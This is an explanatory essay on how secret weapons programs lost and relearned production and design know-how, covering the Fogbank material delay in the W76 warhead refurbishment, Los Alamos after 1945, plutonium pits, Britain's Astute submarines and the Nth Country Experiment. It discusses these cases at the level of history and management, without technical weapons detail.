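| Event | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| New Fogbank facility starts work | March 2005 | About a year later |
| First refurbished W76 | September 2007 | September 2008 |
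| Navy starts putting refurbished warheads on submarines | April 2008 | Rescheduled for April 2009, then missed |

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on solving the production problems and $23 million on developing an alternative material. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, on standby during fiscal year 2008. Part of the standby money was used to keep technicians from losing their skills while they had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

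Some accounts give a higher total. The *Washington Examiner*'s *The Fog of War*, for example, lists $23 million for the alternative and "an additional $69 million", which would total $92 million, but GAO's breakdown shows that the $69 million includes the $23 million. The same article dates Code Blue to September 2007, whereas GAO describes it as an attempt to meet that month's deadline.

The $69 million overrun was a little over 2 percent of the W76 program's 2008 cost estimate of $2.9 billion. This comparison is rough because NNSA's estimate went from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion and then to $2.7 billion in successive years, partly because the planned number of warheads changed and partly because the accounting rules did. The overrun does not include the new Fogbank building, which NNSA would have needed even if every experienced worker had stayed.

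The year's delay caused more trouble than the added cost. The Navy had to replace aging parts in warheads it had expected to swap for refurbished ones. To finish by the original end date, NNSA planned to refurbish more warheads each year, and production officials warned they might not meet the higher rate without extra resources. Any new stoppage at that rate would affect more warheads.

Fogbank probably did not cause all of the Navy's wait for refurbished W76 warheads. In February 2009 NNSA announced that the Navy had accepted the first one into the stockpile. Three months later a Navy spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, for its article *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, that the Navy had received none. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, believed that Fogbank was still the obstacle. NNSA said it had resolved the Fogbank problems and that the only open question concerned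 the arming, fuzing and firing system. In *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis was very skeptical of the watchdog's claim.

### The three-part risk plan

NNSA had recognized the danger seven years before the batches failed. It planned to open the new facility early enough to relearn the process, practice in the pilot plant during construction, and develop an alternative material that was easier to make. It carried out each part of the plan late or incompletely.

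NNSA decided it needed two years of test production, so it set the new facility's opening for March 2005. It planned construction backward from that date and left no time for delays. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and to calibrate instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety guidelines applied. Late in the project, NNSA told the contractor to follow stricter rules for nuclear facilities, which required, for example, equipment that could withstand earthquakes.

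The W76 program manager could not settle the dispute because Y-12 ran the plant's construction and reported to a site office outside his authority. When the plant missed its opening date, he took the matter to NNSA headquarters, which did not resolve it. The one-year delay left half of the planned time for relearning the process.

Staff used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to warhead programs that then had higher priority. NNSA funded more work in 2004, once it expected the main facility to be late. Staff learned from that work that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, and they adjusted the process. But they did less than NNSA had planned, and GAO concluded that they had missed chances to learn more. More practice might have exposed the impurity, depending on whether the pilot plant used starting material from the new cleaning process.

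NNSA considered an alternative material in 2000 but dropped it, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Yet in its own review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment, NNSA had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. The better reasons for dropping the alternative were that Los Alamos's computer models could not yet show conclusively that a substitute would behave the same way, and that the Navy strongly preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. NNSA returned to the idea in March 2007, when it was already facing a long delay and the models had improved. Los Alamos expected to certify the alternative by the end of 2009, by which time Fogbank was back in production and NNSA wanted the substitute only as a reserve.

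The late opening probably did the most harm. GAO observed that the facility's one-year delay "corresponded almost exactly" to that of the whole program. The bad batches appeared about a year after the plant opened, and NNSA needed about another year to produce good material. Had the plant opened on time and the work gone at the same pace, the problem would have appeared around March 2006 and been fixed around spring 2007, a few months before the first warhead was due. This estimate assumes that NNSA would have reacted as urgently with 18 months left as it did with six.

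### The B61 bomb and its substitute plastic

GAO's report also covered the refurbishment of the B61, an Air Force bomb, where NNSA tried to replace a material and failed. In 2001 the laboratories and plants said they would need until September 2008 to refurbish the first bomb. NNSA wanted to finish the B61 before the W76 took up the plants' limited capacity, so it set a date of June 2006. It assumed it could save time by reusing certain materials from the old bombs, including an important plastic, and set the delivery dates before finding out whether this would work.

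Further tests showed that the old plastic did not work properly under certain conditions. NNSA tried to develop a better one, which added $11 million to the cost. NNSA could not produce a substitute that both kept its shape and performed under all the conditions in which aircraft might deliver the bomb.

A change in the requirements helped NNSA get back on schedule. NNSA had been testing the bomb against specifications from the 1960s, and US Strategic Command, which reviews what the military needs from each weapon, decided that one critical requirement was out of date. The command took two years to tell NNSA and another two, until March 2006, to change the requirement. The old plastic was then acceptable, but NNSA no longer made it, so it took the plastic from other B61s that the military was retiring. Meanwhile, officials had cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. NNSA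 finished on schedule in November 2008, at almost twice the planned cost per bomb.

Nobody had made the substitute plastic before, so the failure to make it was not organizational forgetting. The episode does show that a stock of old parts can make up for a lost production capability until the parts run out. It also shows a risk of relying on records. The 1960s requirement stayed on paper after the military stopped operating that way, and engineers spent years trying to meet it without knowing whether anyone still needed it.

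The B61 experience gives reason to doubt that an earlier search for an alternative to Fogbank would have easily solved the W76's problem. A new material can be as hard to master as an old one, and NNSA's plan did not include a stock of retired W76 parts as a backup.

### Lost knowledge or bad management?

Within months of GAO's report, commentators were citing Fogbank as evidence in a debate about the whole American weapons complex. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the delay appeared to confirm old concerns that expertise was being lost as Cold War scientists and engineers retired. Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of Livermore, told the paper, "I don't know how this happened that we forgot how to make fogbank." Walter Pincus of the Washington Post saw the episode as a sign that the complex lacked trained staff and modern facilities.

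The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, read the same GAO report differently. In June 2009, its *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* argued that GAO had found terrible mismanagement, not a lack of technical expertise. Two months later, its *More Fog on FOGBANK* made the milder claim that poor planning and managerial incompetence had mattered "as much, if not more" than the workforce or the buildings.

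A loss of expertise could support the case for resuming nuclear tests, as some arms control advocates feared. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* says people had also cited the loss as a reason to design new replacement warheads. But the group itself took the recovery as proof that the existing programs were more than sufficient.

NNSA said in August 2009 that it "did not lose the recipe" for Fogbank, in a set of questions and answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency said it had faced the challenges expected in starting to produce a complex material, and that retirements had complicated the task. It also said that the new Fogbank was as good as the original, if not better.

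The agency is right about the recipe, since its staff did work from surviving records. But a recipe is explicit knowledge, and the team that followed it could not make usable material for years. GAO states that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material", and Los Alamos's own article has "Lost Knowledge" in its title.

GAO's sentence also counts against the first version of the Center's argument. The Center quoted the report's criticism of risk management, but the report says just as plainly that NNSA lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank when the program began, a gap that good managers would have faced too.

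The claim that expertise eroded generally goes too far in the other direction. GAO made six recommendations to NNSA about schedules, budgets and coordination, and none called for keeping or training production staff. However, Congress had asked GAO to examine how well officials managed the programs, so it was likely to find the causes in management. The people working in 2007 and 2008 were also skilled enough to find a fault that their predecessors had never understood.

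Lost knowledge made the program risky, and poor management caused much of the delay. Even a perfectly managed program would have needed a new building, work in the pilot plant and two years of test production, because the old plant and its staff were gone. The extra year and most of the $69 million were probably avoidable. GAO wrote more cautiously that the delays and cost increases "might have been avoided or mitigated" if NNSA had carried out its plan.

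The two causes also overlap. The late building was a management failure, but GAO attributes part of the risk to Y-12's lack of recent experience in managing construction and applying safety guidelines. The site had gone 30 years without a new manufacturing facility. NNSA had tracked its lost skill in making Fogbank and planned for it, but it seems to have given less thought to whether Y-12 still knew how to open a plant.

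Secrecy's role in the loss is harder to establish. GAO does not blame classification for the thin records or the staff departures, and an ordinary company that closed an unprofitable production line could have lost as much knowledge. But because Fogbank was secret, no outside manufacturer was making it when the government stopped, so there was nobody to buy it from or learn from. NNSA says it still drew on the commercial sector, as well as its own sites, to solve the production problems.

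GAO was still citing the case in March 2020, when one of its directors, Allison Bawden, testified to Congress about explosives for future warheads. She said NNSA had not produced some types of these explosives at scale since 1993.

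## Other secret programs that lost and rebuilt capabilities

Fogbank was one material from one plant, but governments have also had to rebuild a bomb laboratory whose staff had left and a submarine industry that had gone years without an order. These programs recovered at very different speeds, partly because only some could still find people who knew the work.

### Los Alamos after the war

Most of the well-known scientists left Los Alamos in 1945, after the war. Norris Bradbury, a physicist who had held a key post there as a naval officer, succeeded Oppenheimer as director without knowing whether the laboratory had a future. A history from the Y-12 plant describes his remaining staff as overstretched in 1946, when they had to both make the devices for Operation Crossroads, that summer's tests at Bikini atoll, and build a stockpile for the military while more workers left.

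The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency, took over from the Army on January 1, 1947. *Atomic Shield*, the agency's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), calls the laboratory the AEC inherited "but a shell of the wartime organization". In February the AEC's General Advisory Committee, a panel of senior scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, learned that nobody had really explored new weapons for 17 months. Some members thought Bradbury's scientists were of average ability and wondered whether the laboratory should move.

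On April 3 David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, told President Truman in a short report that the supply of bombs was very small and that none was assembled. Civilian teams had always done the assembly, a highly technical job, but they had broken up and the AEC had not finished training military crews to replace them. The country probably had the parts for about seven bombs.

Secrecy had made this decline hard to notice. Until that winter, only General Groves and a very few of his staff had known the size of the stockpile. When the committee needed the numbers, AEC commissioner Robert Bacher recited them while the members kept their notebooks closed. The report to Truman had blanks where the numbers belonged, and Lilienthal filled them in aloud. Bradbury had sent the AEC a full research plan in November 1946, but nobody at its headquarters except Bacher knew anything about weapons.

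A subcommittee of Oppenheimer's panel visited Los Alamos that April. Bradbury had a list of unanswered questions that had held up his planning for more than a year. He brought many of his staff to the meeting and set aside the compartment rules that often governed AEC discussions. Hewlett and Duncan describe the talk as full and frank, and within days the group had agreed on what the laboratory should test and what it should postpone. The looser rules were only part of the reason, because Oppenheimer also knew the subject intimately and his panel could give Bradbury the backing he had lacked.

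Restarting production caused some problems like those Fogbank later had. A Navy site in California had taken over a component that was hard to make, and it failed for months before producing acceptable ones. Bradbury also warned that small changes had crept in as plants resumed making the standard bombs, and he wanted tests to find out whether those changes together might make the bombs less reliable.

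In the spring of 1948, the AEC held a successful test series, Sandstone, in the Pacific. It also moved routine production to other sites so that Los Alamos could concentrate on research. The worst of the trouble therefore lasted about a year after the report to Truman. Its cost can't be separated from that of the AEC's general expansion.

Recovery was quick because people had forgotten little. Those who knew the work had scattered to universities and companies, but they were still alive, and several of the most important returned as advisers. Staff had also begun writing the project's history while they still remembered it. They drafted *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) in 1946 and 1947, about 14 years before the laboratory distributed it.

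### Plutonium pits after Rocky Flats

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most American pits until 1989, when federal agents raided it over environmental violations and production stopped. Officials expected to reopen the line, but then the Cold War ended and the government cancelled further production of the warhead that needed the pits. Contractors had demolished the plant by 2005.

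In 1996 the Energy Department gave Los Alamos the job of making small numbers of plutonium pits. The laboratory had worked with plutonium since the war and still had a building for it, but it had not been a production plant since the 1940s. It delivered its first pit for the stockpile in 2007, 18 years after Rocky Flats stopped production. It made about 30 over the next few years, never more than 11 in a year, and then stopped. In 2013 the laboratory's director halted much of the work in the plutonium building because of safety problems, and full operations took about three years to resume. In October 2024 NNSA announced the first production unit of a new run of pits, for a newer warhead.

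GAO describes a much higher requirement of at least 80 pits a year by 2030, with 30 from Los Alamos and 50 from a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Officials told Congress in 2022 that they would miss the date. In 2023 GAO found $18 billion to $24 billion of likely costs in NNSA's budget documents. In April 2026 NNSA still had no full estimate for the program but expected one that December. According to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023*, it also had no schedule covering all the work, though GAO had asked for one in 2020.

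The Savannah River plant accounts for much of the cost. NNSA (2021) expected to spend $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion on it and to finish between 2032 and 2035. In October 2026 NNSA set a budget of $23.5 billion for the main building alone, more than twice the top of the earlier range for the whole project (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026).

The cost of the pit program is a bad measure of forgotten know-how. NNSA would have needed a modern plutonium factory in any case, just as it would have needed a new building for Fogbank, and its other building projects also run over budget. In GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), two uranium buildings at Y-12 account for about 80 percent of the $4.8 billion in overruns on NNSA's large projects, although Y-12 has worked with uranium since the 1940s. GAO blames poor project management by contractors,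 poor work by suppliers and higher prices.

The most interesting difference from Fogbank is in the records. In the spring issue of its magazine, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that teams at Rocky Flats documented every process in detail, and that these records now help Los Alamos staff make better decisions about pits. An AI search tool covers some of the records. Jason Kritter, who wrote the article, runs the division that looks after them, so he is not a neutral judge of their value. He also mentions tacit lessons, which people have to pass on deliberately.

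The Fogbank team had few records and almost none of the original staff, while Los Alamos had extensive records and people who handled plutonium for other purposes. The comparison therefore cannot show how much the records alone helped. Even with good records, Los Alamos took 11 years from the 1996 assignment to produce the first stockpile pit. Fogbank took eight years from the start of the W76 program, but a pit is a much larger undertaking. Good records probably spared Los Alamos some experiments, but it still needed a building and trained operators.

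NNSA is also spending heavily on practice. Savannah River Site's *NNSA announces approval to begin full construction of SRS specialized training facility* describes a center where operators can rehearse pit work on matching equipment with substitute materials before the real plant is ready. The center is expected to cost $1.4 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Full production approved for Savannah River pit production training center* (2026). By contrast, NNSA withdrew funding from Fogbank's pilot plant in 2003, while the staff were still learning from it.

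Some critics think the United States does not need new pits so soon. Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that NNSA is cutting corners on safety to solve a problem that leading scientists say does not exist. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, estimated in 2006 that most existing pits would last at least a century. If JASON is right, the old pits have served as a reserve while the country relearned how to make them, just as the retired B61s served as a reserve of their plastic.

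### Britain's Astute submarines

In March 1997 Britain's Ministry of Defence ordered three Astute-class attack submarines from GEC Marconi, a company that had never designed a submarine. British designers had last worked on a new class, the Vanguard, almost 20 years earlier. RAND, an American research institute, studied the program for the ministry in 2011, drawing on earlier reports and on interviews with managers and shipyard staff.

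Employment at Barrow, the yard that builds Britain's nuclear submarines, had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard had filled the gap with an oil tanker for the Navy and some amphibious ships. This work kept some designers employed, but such ships are much simpler than a submarine. When the Astute work began, it needed the same people as the surface ships. Many suppliers had left the business, so parts the designers had planned to reuse from older classes were no longer available.

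The ministry had been losing people too. It had 50 staff at Barrow during the Vanguard program and now had four. It gave GEC Marconi the authority to approve the design, which it had always held itself, and adopted a policy of "eyes on, hands off". It assumed that experienced officials would follow the work into industry, but many had already retired or changed careers. GEC Marconi put its design team in Farnborough, in the south of England, away from the Barrow designers who had worked on the Vanguard.

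Both sides also expected new three-dimensional design software to save labour. But the software needed extensive changes before it could handle anything as densely packed as a nuclear submarine, and few British designers had used such tools. To meet the contract's dates, the yard began building with few drawings complete and later had to redo some of the work. In August 2002 the ministry and BAE Systems, which had bought GEC Marconi, found that the program was more than three years late.

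Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, helped under a 2003 agreement between the British and American governments. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on the Astute, a dozen or so at Barrow and the rest in the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard newer methods of assembly. One of them eventually became BAE's director for the project. The ministry took back some of the responsibility it had given away and now has more than 30 people at Barrow.

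The detailed drawings contained knowledge that the yard badly needed, but at first they caused further delay because people had to change how they worked. Barrow's craftsmen were used to sparse drawings and had worked out from experience how to build what they showed. The new drawings specified the steps, so workers had to learn to follow them and designers had to adapt them to the yard.

Some of the missing experience was still in Britain. The shipyard at Barrow had not tested a new submarine for about ten years. Staff at the Plymouth dockyard, who refuelled and repaired the whole fleet, could have helped, but they worked for a different company and nobody brought them in.

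By 2009 the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, over its original price, and the first boat was 57 months late. The Royal Navy commissioned it in August 2010. RAND calls the gap a big contributor but does not say how much of the overrun it caused. Inflation and higher overheads at the yard also raised the cost. RAND criticizes the fact that nobody had estimated what the gap would cost or budgeted for rebuilding the industry, but it does not conclude that Britain should have kept ordering submarines it did not need.

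Britain and the United States already shared submarine secrets, so the United States could lend people when Britain asked for help, six years after signing the submarine contract. In 1946, by contrast, secrecy had prevented Britain from getting American help.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet biological weapons program moved a capability between sites. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, interviewed former participants in the Soviet and American programs for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so it hid much of the work inside a nominally civilian organization, Biopreparat. Military institutes had most of the production experience and shared it sparingly. Many scientists on the civilian side worked under cover stories and saw only part of the effort.

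In 1979 an accident at a military biological weapons plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet leaders then decided to move production to a Biopreparat site at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Ken Alibek, who took charge there in 1983 and later emigrated to the United States, recalled that the site needed about four years to develop its product, although the Soviet Union had made such weapons for decades. The site received written procedures, but Alibek also relied on experienced people from Sverdlovsk and elsewhere.

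Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such delays occur because this kind of know-how belongs to a team that has worked together in one place, so documents or a few transferred experts carry only some of it. Compartments made the problem worse by separating the people who developed a process from those who had to use it. Collins later took a similar view, that some tacit knowledge belongs to a group.

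The evidence is weaker than for the Astute. Much of it comes from participants' memories, and specialists have questioned some of Alibek's claims. Russia has not opened the relevant archives, and the cost of the move is unknown. Stepnogorsk was also a new plant, so starting it up would have taken some of those four years anyway.

### The F-1 engine and the effect of secrecy

Each Saturn V moon rocket lifted off on five F-1 engines. Their manufacturer, Rocketdyne, stopped making them around 1970, and the rocket last flew in 1973. NASA still has the blueprints, despite a popular story that it lost them. American export rules restrict who may see rocket designs, but the F-1 was never secret in the way a warhead is.

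In 2012 and 2013, young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center studied the F-1 engine as a possible basis for new boosters. They took a stored engine apart and scanned its parts to make computer models. In January 2013 they fired one of its major components on a test stand. Ars Technica reported that year that the drawings did not fully match the engines. Workers in the 1960s had built each engine largely by hand and made small adjustments that they kept in their heads or in private notes.

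So a program can lose know-how even when its drawings survive and little about it is secret. In Benkard's analysis, Lockheed forgot how to build an airliner efficiently while its production line was still open. In most of these cases, the stoppage and the loss of staff seem to have done more damage than secrecy did. Secrecy affected how soon people noticed the loss and whom they could ask about it. The Marshall team could examine engines that museums and NASA had kept, and could look for retired builders without first getting them cleared, which nobody can do with a secret component. But NASA did not go on to build a new F-1, so the study doesn't show how long the missing knowledge would have taken to recover.

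| Case | What stopped or moved | Other causes | Effect of secrecy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1945–47 | Staff left; assembly teams broke up | Unclear purpose, poor housing | Hid the small stockpile and slowed decisions | About a year after the 1947 report |
| Plutonium pits | Production ended in 1989 | Plant demolished; safety and construction problems | Little sign of any | 18 years to a limited restart; 80 a year not yet reached |
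| Astute | Almost 20 years without a new submarine design | Staff cuts, new software, confused responsibilities | Foreign help needed a government agreement | First boat 57 months late |
| Stepnogorsk | Production moved to a new site | New plant | Kept developers and users apart | About four years |
| F-1 engine | Production ended around 1970 | Unrecorded handwork | Very little | Components studied; no new engine |

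### Why famous failures mislead

These cases became well known because something went wrong. Auditors investigate late programs, and historians prefer to write about crises. Suppose 100 programs stop and later restart, and 20 of the restarts go badly. If somebody writes about half of the bad restarts but only one in 20 of the good ones, readers will find ten failures and four successes. They might conclude that about 70 percent of restarts go badly, when the true figure is 20 percent.

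Other gaps in the evidence have the opposite effect and hide losses. A government that never tries to restart a production line will not discover that it has forgotten how to run it. Some failures also stay secret. Without GAO's unclassified summary, the public would know little about Fogbank. The cases are good evidence of how programs lose know-how, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

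A less selective study would start from a list of restarts and include the unremarkable ones. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, Large and colleagues, 1993) looked at past attempts to reopen weapons production lines and calculated how much time and money a restart saves compared with producing a new system. It also considered keeping a line "warm" at a low rate and building extra weapons to store. The past restarts give a more encouraging picture than Fogbank, but they have a bias of their own, since governments mostly reopen the lines they expect to reopen easily.

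The U-2 spy plane is probably the best example of a secret capability that survived a long gap in production. Lockheed developed it for the CIA in the 1950s, built a dozen enlarged U-2s in 1967 and 1968, and then built no more for over a decade. In 1979 the Air Force paid the company to reopen the line. The first new aircraft, a research version for NASA, flew in May 1981, and Lockheed delivered more than 30 by the end of the decade. The gap was about as long as Fogbank's, but the earlier planes had stayed in service. Lockheed's engineers had therefore kept repairing and modifying them, and anyone unsure about a part could examine an existing plane.

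Closely related work seems to preserve skill. The United States built its Seawolf submarines after the Cold War while Britain shelved its own ambitious design, and Electric Boat later had people to lend. Barrow's designers also had work, but on ships too different from submarines to keep them in practice. Preserving skill is harder for a warhead plant than it was for Lockheed, because a finished warhead needs far less hands-on work than an aircraft in daily use.

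A cheaper approach is to keep the equipment without continuing the work, and Savannah River may soon test it. HB-Line, a specialized nuclear processing facility at the site, finished its last job in 2018 and was put into what the site calls managed layup. The Energy Department has now decided to restart it. The site says its workforce has the necessary expertise, but much will depend on how much of that expertise comes from people who ran HB-Line before 2018.

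## Whether weapons design skill survives without nuclear tests

When Savannah River restarts HB-Line, its managers will learn how much of the old skill is left by seeing whether the facility runs properly. American nuclear warhead designers have had no comparable check since September 23, 1992, when a team from Los Alamos set off an underground explosion called Divider in Nevada. The anthropologist Laura McNamara recounts the test in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006). Congress had already voted to halt testing, and the country went more than thirty years without another test, but the weapons laboratories still had to certify every year that the warheads would work.

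### The uninvention argument

Defence scholars commonly say that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that in a qualified sense the world could. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Explicit knowledge is not enough to design a nuclear weapon. Designers also need judgment, a feel for which calculations they can trust and which small changes matter.
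2. They acquire this judgment over years, by working beside senior designers and by seeing tests confirm or refute their predictions.
3. If design and testing stop for long enough, perhaps two generations, everyone who has the judgment will die without passing it on.
4. A state that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent them, even if it still had the drawings, the instructions and some old weapons to examine.

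The two sociologists also described an "accidental uninvention", in which a government keeps its warheads but stops testing them. Designers with test experience retire, and their successors must judge whether aging warheads are still sound. This version matters more in practice because it can happen without any decision to disarm.

### Evidence from designers and from new nuclear states

The wartime physicists expected the design work to be easy. MacKenzie and Spinardi recall in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. Knowledge of physics was therefore not enough, although some of what was missing may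 have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs called codes, which were 100,000 to a million lines long. One designer estimated that the codes explained 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. A prediction counted as pretty good if the energy of the explosion came within 25 percent of it. After a test, designers adjusted the code to fit the measurements, and sometimes a code gave the right answer without anyone knowing why.

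One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up, saying the subject was "too dynamic". A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Estimates of the number of good designers in the country in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

Much of this judgment was collective. Younger designers took their results to colleagues who had experience with nuclear tests, and few proposals reached a test in Nevada. Factories also depended on the designers' judgment. When a part had a nick or a scratch, the plant sent a report to the laboratory, and a designer decided whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each type of weapon.

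Many interviewees opposed a test ban, so they had a motive to stress what only testing could teach. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority in the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their codes. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the designers interviewed had spent their careers on compact, highly refined warheads, which are sensitive to small changes. Simpler and larger weapons are less sensitive, and the interviews provide little evidence of how much judgment those require.

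MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore also looked at how long each country took to get its first bomb.

| Country | Start of program | First test | Years | Help with weapon design from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Documents from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
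| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Very little, from the Soviet Union |

None of the later programs was faster than the first, even though their scientists all knew a bomb was possible. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. According to American officials, Pakistan received a complete and proven design from China, but its engineers still took several years to master it.

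By 1991 Iraq had bought much of the equipment it needed from Western companies, searched the open literature thoroughly and obtained relevant software. After about fifteen years it still had no settled design, and its main weakness was a lack of skilled people. It is hard to separate the effect of this weakness from that of an Israeli air raid in 1981, which destroyed Iraq's planned source of nuclear material and left it with a harder way to get some.

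That difficulty affects the whole table, because every country in it had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material as well as design a weapon. The years therefore do not measure the difficulty of design alone. Some of the evidence also counts against the argument. The later nuclear states' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the necessary judgment comes only from testing. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs also did so faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that tacit knowledge may matter less for that step.

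They also conceded that a state starting again would know the task was possible and could draw on related skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives. It might also settle for a much cruder weapon than any existing program had aimed for. Livermore had tried something similar in the 1960s.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s American officials worried about which country would be the next to get the bomb, and they called it the "Nth country". In the spring of 1964 Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The National Security Archive (2025) has collected what the government has released about the project.

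The laboratory isolated the three from its weapons staff. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody would give away an answer through a facial expression. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back.

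The project was supposed to last a year. Dobson and Selden finished their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and staged a "hypothetical test" the following April. They then spent months briefing government agencies without knowing whether the design was any good. After their last briefing at Livermore, the weapons designer James Frank told them that the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to the Hiroshima explosion.

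This is strong evidence against the simplest reading of the uninvention argument. If even a basic design depended on judgment handed down inside weapons laboratories, the three should have failed. They also chose a harder task than they needed to, passing over a type of weapon they could have designed much sooner, partly because they found it less interesting. Two Livermore reviewers pointed out that a government in a hurry might have chosen the quicker design. A state that had lost all its designers could presumably find a few physicists able to do as well as these three.

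But Frank did not think just any three physicists would have succeeded. The laboratory was selective, and he placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. The government still withholds the conclusions about the design, so outsiders cannot judge it themselves.

Nobody built the weapon, either. The report apparently contained enough detail for a machine shop to work from, but Collins's laser builders often had detailed instructions too, and found out what was missing only when the laser didn't work. The experiment assumed that the Nth country already had explosives plants, workshops and a test bunker. It also assumed a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, with several hundred employees. Manufacturing can go wrong even when the instructions are correct, as it did with Fogbank.

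The three also benefited from other people's experience with weapons. When they needed an experiment, working designers calculated the result, whereas a real Nth country would have had to carry it out with inexperienced staff. Experienced weapons designers judged the final design. In a country where nobody had ever tested a weapon, nobody could have vouched for an equally good design with the same authority. Dobson and Selden believed their design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

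Nautilus concludes that access to nuclear material was the limiting factor, not scientific know-how. That is reasonable for the basic design of a simple bomb, but the experiment did not test the know-how needed to build one. Frank himself told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, while most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

A narrower version of the uninvention argument still holds. Able newcomers could probably learn the principles of a crude weapon from books, but they would find it much harder to develop the judgment to tell whether a small change matters in a refined warhead. A laboratory maintaining an old stockpile needs that judgment all the time.

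### A reply from inside the laboratories

After 1992 the laboratories adopted stockpile stewardship, a program that relies on inspections of aging warheads, smaller experiments and computer simulation. McNamara, who studied Los Alamos from the inside, found that weapons work was both more stable and more contested than MacKenzie and Spinardi had imagined.

One reason for the stability may be that weapons knowledge is spread over many specialties, so it does not depend only on a few dozen designers. Negotiating between those specialties is also a skill. If an inspector finds that a part has changed colour, a chemist may be able to explain the change, an engineer may know what the part has to withstand, and a designer has to decide whether the warhead is still sound. Each has to know what to ask the others and how far to trust their answers. A laboratory could keep all three people and still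 lose the ability to settle such questions if they rarely had to do it together.

The reports on scratched parts that MacKenzie and Spinardi described are an example of this kind of exchange. The skill can presumably decay like any other, but a laboratory can practise it without nuclear tests. Inspections of aging weapons should help, because they give specialists from different fields new problems to work on together.

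The Reliable Replacement Warhead project, for which Congress provided $25 million in 2006, offered another chance to practise. It aimed to replace Cold War warheads with a design that had very large margins against failure, so that the laboratories could certify it without a test. Congress later stopped the funding, and nobody built the warhead. The design work could still have helped the laboratories relearn how to design warheads, because staff who had joined since 1992 had few other chances to work on a complete new design.

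Such an exercise gives people from different specialties practice in negotiating a design, but it does less for designers' judgment, because without a test they don't learn whether the design is good. The large margins were also meant to help the warhead tolerate errors, which reduces the judgment it requires. Although this doesn't restore lost skill, it may be a sensible way to cope with the loss.

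McNamara came to Los Alamos as a doctoral student in 1997 and spent six years there observing and interviewing weapons staff. Some joked to her that they were relics or dinosaurs. A senior engineer who kept souvenirs from twenty years of tests in his or her office asked her how one saves "a dying culture". From 1993 to 1996 the laboratory hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left. One group of specialists in measuring explosions lost most of its members to retirement between 1996 and 2000.

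McNamara thought that nuclear tests brought newcomers into the laboratory's community as well as producing data. Preparing a test could take several years and involve hundreds of people, from physicists to crane operators and secretaries, and nobody understood all of it. Newcomers began with peripheral tasks and took on more responsibility with each test, learning both their job and their place in the community. When testing stopped, the laboratory lost this way of bringing people in, and she doubted that archives could replace it. A memo written for a test made sense to the people preparing that test, but its meaning faded once they had dispersed.

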